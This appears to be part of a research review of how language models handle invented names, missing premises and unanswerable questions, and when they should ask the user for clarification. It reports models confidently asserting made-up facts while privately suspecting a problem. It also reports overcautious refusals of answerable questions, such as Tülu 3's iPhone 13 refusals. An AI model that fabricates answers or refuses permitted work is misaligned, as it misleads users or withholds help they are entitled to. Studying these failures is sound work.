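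However, the "unknown" entities came from Wikidata, so they were generally real. The feature indicates that the model can't recall facts about something, not that the thing doesn't exist.

### A default tendency to decline

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks the model a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, but familiar names activate "known entity" features that suppress this group. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The name Michael Batkin does not activate the known-entity features, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

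Declining was the right response whether or not a sportsman called Michael Batkin exists. The wording was less good, because the model replied that it could not find a definitive record of him, as if it had searched for one.

This mechanism can fail when a name is only partly familiar to the model. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the known-entity features, more weakly than Jordan's but apparently enough to stop the model from declining. The model did decline when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a real but less famous author.

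The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan. But other work also suggests that recognising a name is separate from knowing the facts. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Gemma places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that changing its entity features still affects this wrong answer.

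Models can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to memory. Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, refused to answer questions about the iPhone 13, even though the phone came out in 2021 and Llama's training data run to December 2023. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this to a few training examples containing refusals to give technical details of the phone. The model had apparently learned to refuse whenever the phone's name came up.

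### Obscure or invented?

The doctor needs to know whether a model can distinguish an obscure drug from an invented one. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, made a similar comparison with athletes, using four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models answered questions about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Before each answer began, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the model's internal activity was. If a(i) is the activity of unit i in one layer:

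p(i) = a(i)² / Σ a(j)², summing over every unit j

Concentration = Σ p(i)²

The concentration is 1 if only one unit is active and 0.001 if 1,000 units are equally active. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the same shares, another measure of spread, and trained a classifier on labelled examples. The table gives each method's chance of correctly ordering a random pair of athletes, one from each group. Guessing would score 0.5.

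| Groups compared | Better of concentration and entropy | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

These signals mainly track fame. They separate famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, but are much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones. Even that weaker separation may come partly from the spelling of the invented names. The lowest score, 0.70, is weak evidence of any difference, because Brzezinka reported the score from the best layer for each model. In the comparison of famous and invented athletes, the same procedure reached about 0.70 in 5% of trials with randomly shuffled labels.

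The models almost never declined to answer, even when the internal signal was clear. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, so at least 837 of the 840 answers about invented athletes were plain assertions. The prompt asked for a single sentence, which may have discouraged caveats. More generally, scoring rules that reward guessing may also encourage models to answer rather than decline.

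### PhantomBench

The name "Clutterine" comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tested 21 models on 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen made the terms by blending and replacing words in real ones, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made the names by joining common patterns to less common words, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any term or name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

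The researchers asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, and what date and place went with it. An LLM judge decided whether each answer abstained, which included expressing doubt or pointing out a problem with the question. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that did not abstain. Six models answered questions about the whole collection:

| Hallucination rate | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
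|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |

The paper's abstract gives average rates "as high as 86.7% in some cases". That figure is for one model and one kind of question, and three of the six models averaged about 10% or less.

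A question about a thing's meaning or date assumes that the thing exists, and models often answered as if it did. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false positive answer to only 2.8% of questions about whether the term existed, but explained the meaning of 35.0% of the terms. The doctor should therefore ask whether Clutterine exists before asking what it treats. This doesn't always help, because for invented events, works and places, the same model's rates were 29.3% when asked whether they existed and 28.6% when the question assumed they did.

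Larger models were not reliably better. When asked what invented names meant, Qwen 3 hallucinated 31.0% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 9.9% at 14 billion and 23.5% at 32 billion. Reasoning models often did badly on questions that assumed the invented terms existed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B seemed to improve when it reasoned for longer, but the comparison is unreliable because the model often ran out of space before answering. At the longer setting, it finished only 24.5% of its answers about where invented terms came from, and the researchers excluded the rest.

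The hallucination rate may sometimes be too high. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list of invented terms, but it has an obvious meaning, skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that explained this would not necessarily have made anything up. The rate can also be too low, because a model can abstain and still make errors in the same answer. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining answers by hand and found false information in 17.2% of them.

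A low rate may also reflect general caution. The three models with the lowest averages also tended to abstain more often on common, real things. Models treated rare real things much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the abstention rate on invented things correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare things and at 0.322 with the rate on common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented things to study how models handle rare ones. This similarity is a problem for the doctor, because a model that declines to describe Clutterine might well decline to describe a rare real drug too.

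### Evidence from newer models

The newest commercial models in PhantomBench are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which are far from the strongest of late 2026. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a related problem, measuring how often they recommend software packages that don't exist. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an earlier study, had also scored 3.6%. The models made up these names themselves, so the result does not show how they would respond to a name invented by a user.

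In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer final answers than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only one of its answers was wrong. The other two models had much higher error rates. Claude may have left some problems unanswered for reasons other than uncertainty. It refused every problem in one group that involved encoded text, apparently because of a safety filter.

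### When unfamiliarity is evidence of non-existence

How much a model's unfamiliarity with a name reveals depends on how well known the thing would be if it were real. Let c be the chance that the model would recognise a real thing of that kind, and g the chance that it would wrongly recognise an invented one. The likelihood ratio for an unfamiliar name is:

P(unfamiliar | real) / P(unfamiliar | invented) = (1 − c) / (1 − g)

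The table uses illustrative values of c, with g set at 5%. The last two columns give the chance that the drug is real if the model does not recognise it.

| If real, the drug would be | c | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by millions of people | 99% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Used by some specialists | 60% | 30% | 79% |
| Sold briefly in one country | 10% | 49% | 90% |
| Newer than the training data | 5% | 50% | 90% |

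If someone describes Clutterine as one of the world's best-selling drugs, the model's failure to recognise it is strong evidence that the description is false, as in the Nixon inference. If the drug is described as sold briefly in one country, the failure is almost no evidence. If the drug is described as newer than the training data, the failure is not evidence against it, because the model would be equally unlikely to recognise a real name and an invented one.

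Models are also unreliable about when their training data end. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates that developers and models give with estimates from a test of the models' knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives January 2025 and the test's later estimate is December 2024, but the model gave April 2024. If the model relied on its own date, it might attribute its unfamiliarity with a supposedly famous event from autumn 2024 to its cutoff, when that unfamiliarity would be good evidence that the event did not happen.

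Familiarity does not prove existence either, because people write about hoaxes and fictional things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examines models trained on documents that present invented things as real. It pairs each invented thing with a real one of the same type, such as an invented mineral with a real mineral, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each being real. The average for real things stayed at about 95% in every model, so if a model became much worse at telling the two apart, it would have to be because it accepted invented things as real.

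Searching the web can help when memory is uninformative. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chat models with web search often declined to answer questions about invented things, probably because the search found no matches. But an agent may still answer from memory after a failed search. A gap in the model's memory and a failed search are also not independent evidence, because a drug that few people have written about is likely to be missing from both the training data and the search results. A doctor would learn more from an official drug register that lists every licensed medicine, even those few people have written about.

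## Recognising that a question cannot be answered

A question can leave out a fact that its answer depends on. Suppose James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. He runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. If the problem doesn't give the length of a sprint, nobody can work out the distance, and the best possible answer is nine times that length.

To handle the shortened problem, a model must notice that the length of the sprints is missing, conclude that no definite answer follows without it, and tell the user so instead of making up a number. Noticing a gap isn't enough, because some gaps don't matter. The length is irrelevant, for example, if the user asks only how many sprints James runs. In tests from 2025, models very often suspected that a problem had no answer but gave one anyway.

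### Problems with one number removed

In April 2025, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested models on problems like the one about James. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to a question Q that follow logically from the facts P. Removing one fact makes the problem unsolvable if:

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without that fact, Q)| ≠ 1

The bars count the answers in the set, so the complete problem must have exactly one answer and the shortened one must not. The researchers made four sets of unsolvable problems:

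| Problems | Number | How the researchers made them unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 50 | They generated expressions with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b) |
| Easy word problems | 300 | They swapped the questions, so that a story about cookies might end by asking about pencils |
| Harder school problems | 582 | They removed one number at random, then discarded any problem that people could still solve |
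| Competition mathematics | 58 | They chose suitable problems by hand and removed one necessary fact |

A response counted as abstaining if the model identified the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for it. GPT-4o graded the responses. The table shows the results for the harder school problems, with lengths in tokens:

| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, number missing | Abstained, number missing |
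|---|---|---|---|
| **Not trained to reason** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 216 | 210 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
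| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

The reasoning models mostly wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the other models wrote slightly less. The extra text rarely led to the right conclusion. On average, these reasoning models abstained on 29% of the unsolvable problems and the others on 49%. However, o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table, so reasoning does not prevent a model from abstaining.

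The fairest comparison is between s1.1 and Qwen2.5-32B, because s1.1 was made by training that Qwen model to reason. Abstention fell from 44% to 16% after this training.

Most models abstained on 84% to 99% of the swapped questions, although s1.1 abstained on only 57%. A swapped question is obviously wrong, such as one about pencils after a story about cookies. A problem with one number missing still reads like a normal problem, and the reader may not notice the gap until the calculation needs that number.

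### Suspecting a gap and answering anyway

Fan and colleagues then looked for where the reasoning models went wrong. They split each model's reasoning into steps and had GPT-4o check every step for doubts about whether the problem was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its responses to the harder school problems, on average at about the second step. s1.1 did so in every response. Both models then usually carried on, rereading the question and guessing what the user might have meant. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about four times when the problem was complete.

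These models may have noticed the missing number, but a high rate of doubt alone is weak evidence of that. Developers train reasoning models to question their own work, and a model that doubts every problem would also doubt the unsolvable ones. To show that a model recognises unsolvable problems, researchers need to show that it responds differently to them than to solvable ones.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Some still invented the missing fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and others kept repeating their reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

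The researchers interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts in which the model had been repeating itself, it could reply "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is less impressive because the researchers asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

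Better evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. If x is the list of numbers at one token and θ is a list of learned weights, the probe computes:

P(unanswerable) = σ(θ · x)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe averages this probability over all the tokens so far. The researchers trained it on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. On new problems, it became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and in most cases it was over 80% accurate by the end.

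The models' activity therefore contains information about whether a problem is solvable, but this doesn't show that a model has concluded there is no answer. The probe reads activity from the reasoning text, so it might be detecting the model's written doubts, or just signs of a calculation that isn't working. The title's claim that models err "knowingly" is stronger than the evidence. The information about solvability often has too little effect on the final answer.

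### Using the internal signal

Liu and colleagues used the probe to build a remedy. It checks the model's activity at natural breaks in the reasoning, such as the word "wait". If the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable is high enough, the program inserts an instruction. This warns that information may be missing, forbids guessing and tells the model to answer "I don't know" if anything it needs is undefined. The program also lets the model stop reasoning early. The table shows the effect on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems:

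| Model | Abstained on unsolvable, before | After | Right on solvable, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

After the change, abstention rose sharply and accuracy on solvable problems barely changed. Some of the new abstentions were made for the wrong reason. Qwen3-14B abstained on 78.2% of the unsolvable problems but gave a correct explanation for only 69.0%.

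The inserted instruction was essential. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could stop early but didn't receive the instruction, it invented answers to 35.2% of the unsolvable problems, up from 25.0%. A model that stops early still has to choose between guessing and saying "I don't know". The remedy also requires access to the model's internal activity, so someone who uses a commercial model through a website can't apply it.

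### Different reasons for not answering

Missing numbers are only one reason why a question may have no definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. They sorted the questions into six categories, only two of which involve information missing from what the user wrote:

| Category | Why the model should not give a definite answer | Is something missing from the prompt? |
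|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail, such as the length of a sprint | Yes |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear, as when someone asks for the population of Georgia | Yes |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | No, the model's knowledge is out of date |
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | No |
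| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | No |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience | No |

AbstentionBench's categories can overlap, and they call for different replies. If a user leaves out the length of a sprint, the model can ask for it, but no extra detail from the user would help with a question that nobody can answer. A good overall score on AbstentionBench therefore doesn't mean that a model detects missing facts.

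Models did very well on one set of questions with unknown answers, but abstained on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical dataset. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to average abstention.

The best-known result is that training a model to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from two pairs of models, not all 20. One pair was s1.1 and Qwen2.5-32B, and the other was a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the Llama model it came from. Both reasoning models also did worse on mathematics and science questions with missing context, although they had trained on similar subjects.

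Two further experiments support this. Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. When allowed to reason for longer, s1.1 solved more of the solvable problems but abstained no more often on the unsolvable ones, and on one dataset it abstained less often. Results for o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty while working and then gave definite answers. When doubts in the reasoning were counted as abstentions, the models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, but also on more of the answerable ones. The problem was worst for models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own work. This supports the concern that the high rates of suspicion Fan and colleagues reported partly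 reflect a general habit of doubting.

A simpler remedy was a system prompt that described when a model should abstain. It made both reasoning models and others abstain more often, without causing many more unnecessary refusals. Developers can use it with any model, but it works only for the kinds of problem they thought to describe.

### Scores for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3

The models in those studies are now old. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, report AbstentionBench results for three newer ones, using one dataset from each category. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

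| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| Underspecified intent | 100.0% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Stale | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |
| Answer unknown | 100.0% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Subjective | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% |

The first row is the closest to the problem about James because it uses mathematical word problems that lack information. All three models answered about a third of these problems when they should have abstained. They did the arithmetic almost perfectly on the solvable problems, getting between 95.7% and 100% right and declining none.

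The sample was probably small, since the percentages fit a set of 100 problems, 53 of them unsolvable (62.3% would be 33 out of 53). The true rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 50% to 75%, and the differences between the three models are not meaningful. The scores may also be similar because some of the "unsolvable" problems have an obvious answer under a natural assumption. All three models might make that assumption and lose points on the same problems.

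The low scores for stale questions are harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest training cutoff among their models. A newer model may have learned the current answer, and if so, it should give that answer.

Leading models from late 2025 often answered problems with missing information. Nobody seems to have published AbstentionBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether they still do this.

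### Missing facts in one document or several

Outside mathematics, the missing fact is often one that a document should have supplied. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) took questions that models could answer from an accompanying text and altered the question or the text to create six kinds of flaw. One kind removed a necessary fact from the text, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Others included contradictions, ambiguous wording and false assumptions in the question. Some alterations were mild enough that a model should still answer, while others required it to refuse and give the right reason. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

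Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single passages, refusing with the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%.

Missing facts were the easiest flaw to recognise in a single passage and among the harder ones in several documents. The averages for all the models tested were:

| What models did when a necessary fact was missing | One passage | Several documents |
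|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| Refused because information was missing | 88.1% | 28.7% |
| Refused for another reason | 0.4% | 14.4% |

To establish that a fact is missing from several documents, a model has to check every one, and each adds a chance of finding something that looks like an answer. Faulty test items explain only a small part of the difference between multi-document and single-passage results, since an expert who checked a sample approved 88.3% of the multi-document items and 93.1% of the single-passage items.

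The overall scores are somewhat harsh because a refusal had to name the right flaw. One kind of flaw was a mismatch in detail, such as when a question asks for the average income in a city but the text gives only two people's salaries. When given a single passage, models attributed 81.9% of these flaws to missing information, which counted as wrong. A user would probably be happy with that explanation, since the other residents' incomes are missing.

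RefusalBench also shows that counting only the refusals a model should have made is misleading. With single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Many of the answerable questions had a mild flaw, so this isn't the rate to expect with ordinary questions. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (correlation −0.78).

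### Nonsense questions

More recent results come from BullshitBench v2, whose 100 questions use real technical terms but make no sense. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one about how much the font weight of a company's invoices, as opposed to the colours of its financial dashboards, explains changes in its earnings. Supplying a missing number would not make this question answerable. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model will reject a false assumption, so it is closer to the "false premise" category than to the problem about James.

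Arena, a website that compares models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, the highest rate among 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rate was 78% for Qwen 3.5, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lowest rate was 2%. Three models graded every response and agreed about 80% of the time.

These scores partly measure style. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, argues that the benchmark rewards refusing to engage as well as detecting nonsense. A model that points out the problem and then tries to help gets a lower grade than one that refuses. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. A high score is good evidence that a model is willing to challenge a user, but weak evidence that it challenges the right questions.

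Both newer benchmarks weaken the general claim that reasoning reduces abstention. In RefusalBench, giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens to think improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. In BullshitBench, more reasoning lowered the scores of several model families, but not all. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of training a model to reason, which is also different from switching reasoning on. The 2025 evidence of harm is fairly strong for the models tested, but developers may be able to avoid that harm by also training models to recognise unanswerable questions.

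### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and testing reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right gains an average of 0.05 points by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know".

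Their proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers. The tester picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, its average score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 90% confidence gains an average of 0.6 points by answering, and one with 60% confidence loses an average of 0.6.

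When a fact may be missing, p depends on two things:

p = P(the question has an answer) × P(the model's answer is right, if there is one)

Suppose a model is 95% sure of its arithmetic but only 70% sure that the problem contains everything it needs. Its chance of being right is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. At a threshold of 0.75 it should abstain, because it would lose an average of 0.34 points by answering. At a threshold of 0.5 it should answer. A model that accounts only for errors in its arithmetic will be far too confident in both cases.

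The argument fits the finding that models suspect a gap and continue anyway. If nearly all training problems have an answer, a suspicion that something is missing is nearly always a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one training problem in 1,000 is unsolvable, and that a model suspects 95% of the unsolvable problems and 5% of the others. Only about 2% of the problems it suspects are unsolvable, so ignoring the suspicion is the right policy in training. If half of a test's problems are unsolvable, the same suspicion is right 95% of the time, and ignoring it is a serious mistake. No one has shown that the habit develops this way, but Tülu 3 did abstain less after training on verifiably correct answers, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

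The habit can also spread from one model to another. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The Qwen model then wrote much longer answers to school problems and abstained less often when a number was missing.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Some developers already train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, a penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, so this reward trains a model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

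Pan and colleagues tried to improve on this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. During training, the model attempts each question eight times. If it gives n(c) right answers and n(w) wrong ones, the method adjusts the training signal for any abstentions by:

1 − 2 × n(c) / [n(c) + n(w)]

With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the adjustment is about +0.67, which encourages abstaining. With five right and one wrong, it is −0.67.

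The adjustment made little difference to word problems with missing information. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters abstained on 63.8% of them with the adjustment and 65.5% with the fixed reward, while Qwen3-8B abstained on 97.6% and 97.5%. The 656 training questions all had answers, and none had a number removed, but many were about facts the model didn't know. Qwen3-8B's high score may mean that learning to admit ignorance also helps with missing premises, but Pan and colleagues don't report its score before training. Liu and colleagues found that the untrained version already abstained on 80% of a sample from the same dataset when the prompt invited it to.

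### The cost of declining too often

A model can avoid every wrong answer by never answering, but under Kalai and colleagues' rule it would score zero and miss the points it could have earned on questions it knew. With t = 0.75, it gives up an average of 0.6 points each time it declines a question it is 90% sure about.

In practice, an unnecessary refusal may do more harm than a missed point, for example if it delays a patient's treatment. Suppose a model loses one point for declining a question that has an answer. The earlier model, which is 70% sure that the problem is complete, would then lose 0.70 points on average by declining and 0.34 by answering, so it should answer even though its confidence is below the threshold. The right threshold for a user therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

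Whether a remedy is worthwhile also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. With Liu and colleagues' remedy, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly abstained on about 150 more of the 284 unsolvable problems and solved about seven fewer of the 284 solvable ones. The gain far outweighs the loss when half of the problems are unsolvable. If only one in 100 were unsolvable, the same rates would give about 0.5 more correct abstentions and 2.4 fewer right answers per 100 problems. The remedy would then be worthwhile only if a correct abstention was worth several right answers.

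A single fixed level of caution can't suit all these situations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions. Testers could then check whether a model answers more freely when the penalty is small and abstains more when it is large. The paper recommends adding these penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, because specialised tests of hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

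## Asking for the missing information

If a problem leaves out the length of James's sprints, a model can ask the user for it instead of guessing or answering "I don't know". To ask a good clarifying question, the model must detect that something is missing, identify which missing item would change its answer, and judge whether the reply is worth interrupting the user. Asking what shoes James wears, for example, wouldn't help it calculate the distance.

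### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s: ask when the expected gain from the reply exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let θ be what the user wants, b(θ) the probability that the model gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) how good action a would be if the user wants θ. For a question q with possible replies y:

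Value of acting now: V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

Value of asking first: V(b, q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b updated on y)

Value of information: VoI(q) = V(b, q) − V(b)

The model subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value. If the highest result is above zero, it asks that question. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a quarterly report for the wrong kind of quarter. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance the user means a calendar quarter and a 30% chance they mean a quarter of the company's financial year. A wrong report wastes 60 minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes five.

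| The user means | Chance | Cost of a calendar report | Cost of a financial-year report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter | 70% | 0 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Financial-year quarter | 30% | 60 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Expected cost | | 18 minutes | 42 minutes |

Without asking, the agent's best choice is the calendar report, with an expected loss of 18 minutes. A clear reply would prevent that loss, so the question is worth 18 minutes and the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure of the calendar quarter, the question would be worth only three minutes and the agent should proceed without asking. The break-even point is a 5/60, or 8.3%, chance of being wrong.

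The value of a question also depends on whether the user can answer it. If there is only a 50% chance that they know which quarter they need, the question is worth nine minutes. A question is worth nothing if every reply would lead to the same action, even if the model is very uncertain.

Sometimes it is better to state an assumption than to ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that don't notice the gap. If the agent writes "calendar quarter" at the top of the report, the user can spot a mistake immediately. Suppose this reduces the time lost to a wrong report to 15 minutes. The expected loss from proceeding is then 4.5 minutes, slightly less than the loss from asking. This wouldn't work for an action that the user can't reverse, such as deleting files.

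*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes an agent for each question it asks, with a further penalty if the question is hard to read and another if the reply was unlikely to be useful.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games in which identifying an animal earned one point and diagnosing a patient earned ten. The model estimated all the probabilities itself. The table shows the average score for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

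| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model reached a chosen level of confidence. Dong and colleagues gave these alternatives an advantage by using the results to pick the best setting for each cost of asking. Even so, the rule did better when the cost was low. At the highest cost, the best policy was never to ask, and the rule did worse. With accurate probabilities, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, because it allows a question only when the expected gain is positive. The model probably overestimated the value of the replies.

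### Choosing the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify what information a problem is missing. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. The model can ask how many she had at first, ask how many she ate, or say that it doesn't need to ask anything. Only the first choice is right. A question is right if the problem doesn't already give or imply its answer, and that answer is enough to solve the problem.

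The benchmark has four kinds of problem. Two use school mathematics, written as words or as equations. The logic problems give rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model must choose which fact about Alice would settle a question about her. The planning problems are about rearranging blocks when part of the starting arrangement is unknown. The table shows how often each model chose a right question, with no worked examples in the prompt:

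| Model | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The mathematics problems were much smaller, averaging about four variables, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. The larger problems are still easy for a conventional program, which searched up to ten steps back from the goal and chose a right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

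A model might choose the wrong question because it can't solve that kind of problem. To check this, Li and colleagues put the missing fact back, asked the models to solve the complete problems, and kept only the problems that a model solved in at least one version. Gemini still chose a right question only 53.8% of the time on planning problems it could solve, and GPT-4o only 33.4%.

On logic problems, the same filter barely changed the scores, which Li and colleagues take to suggest that models that reason well may still struggle to identify what is missing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the complete logic problems have true-or-false answers, so a model that guesses will often get at least one version right. Gemma 2 2B passed the filter on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems but chose a right question for only 0.09% of them.

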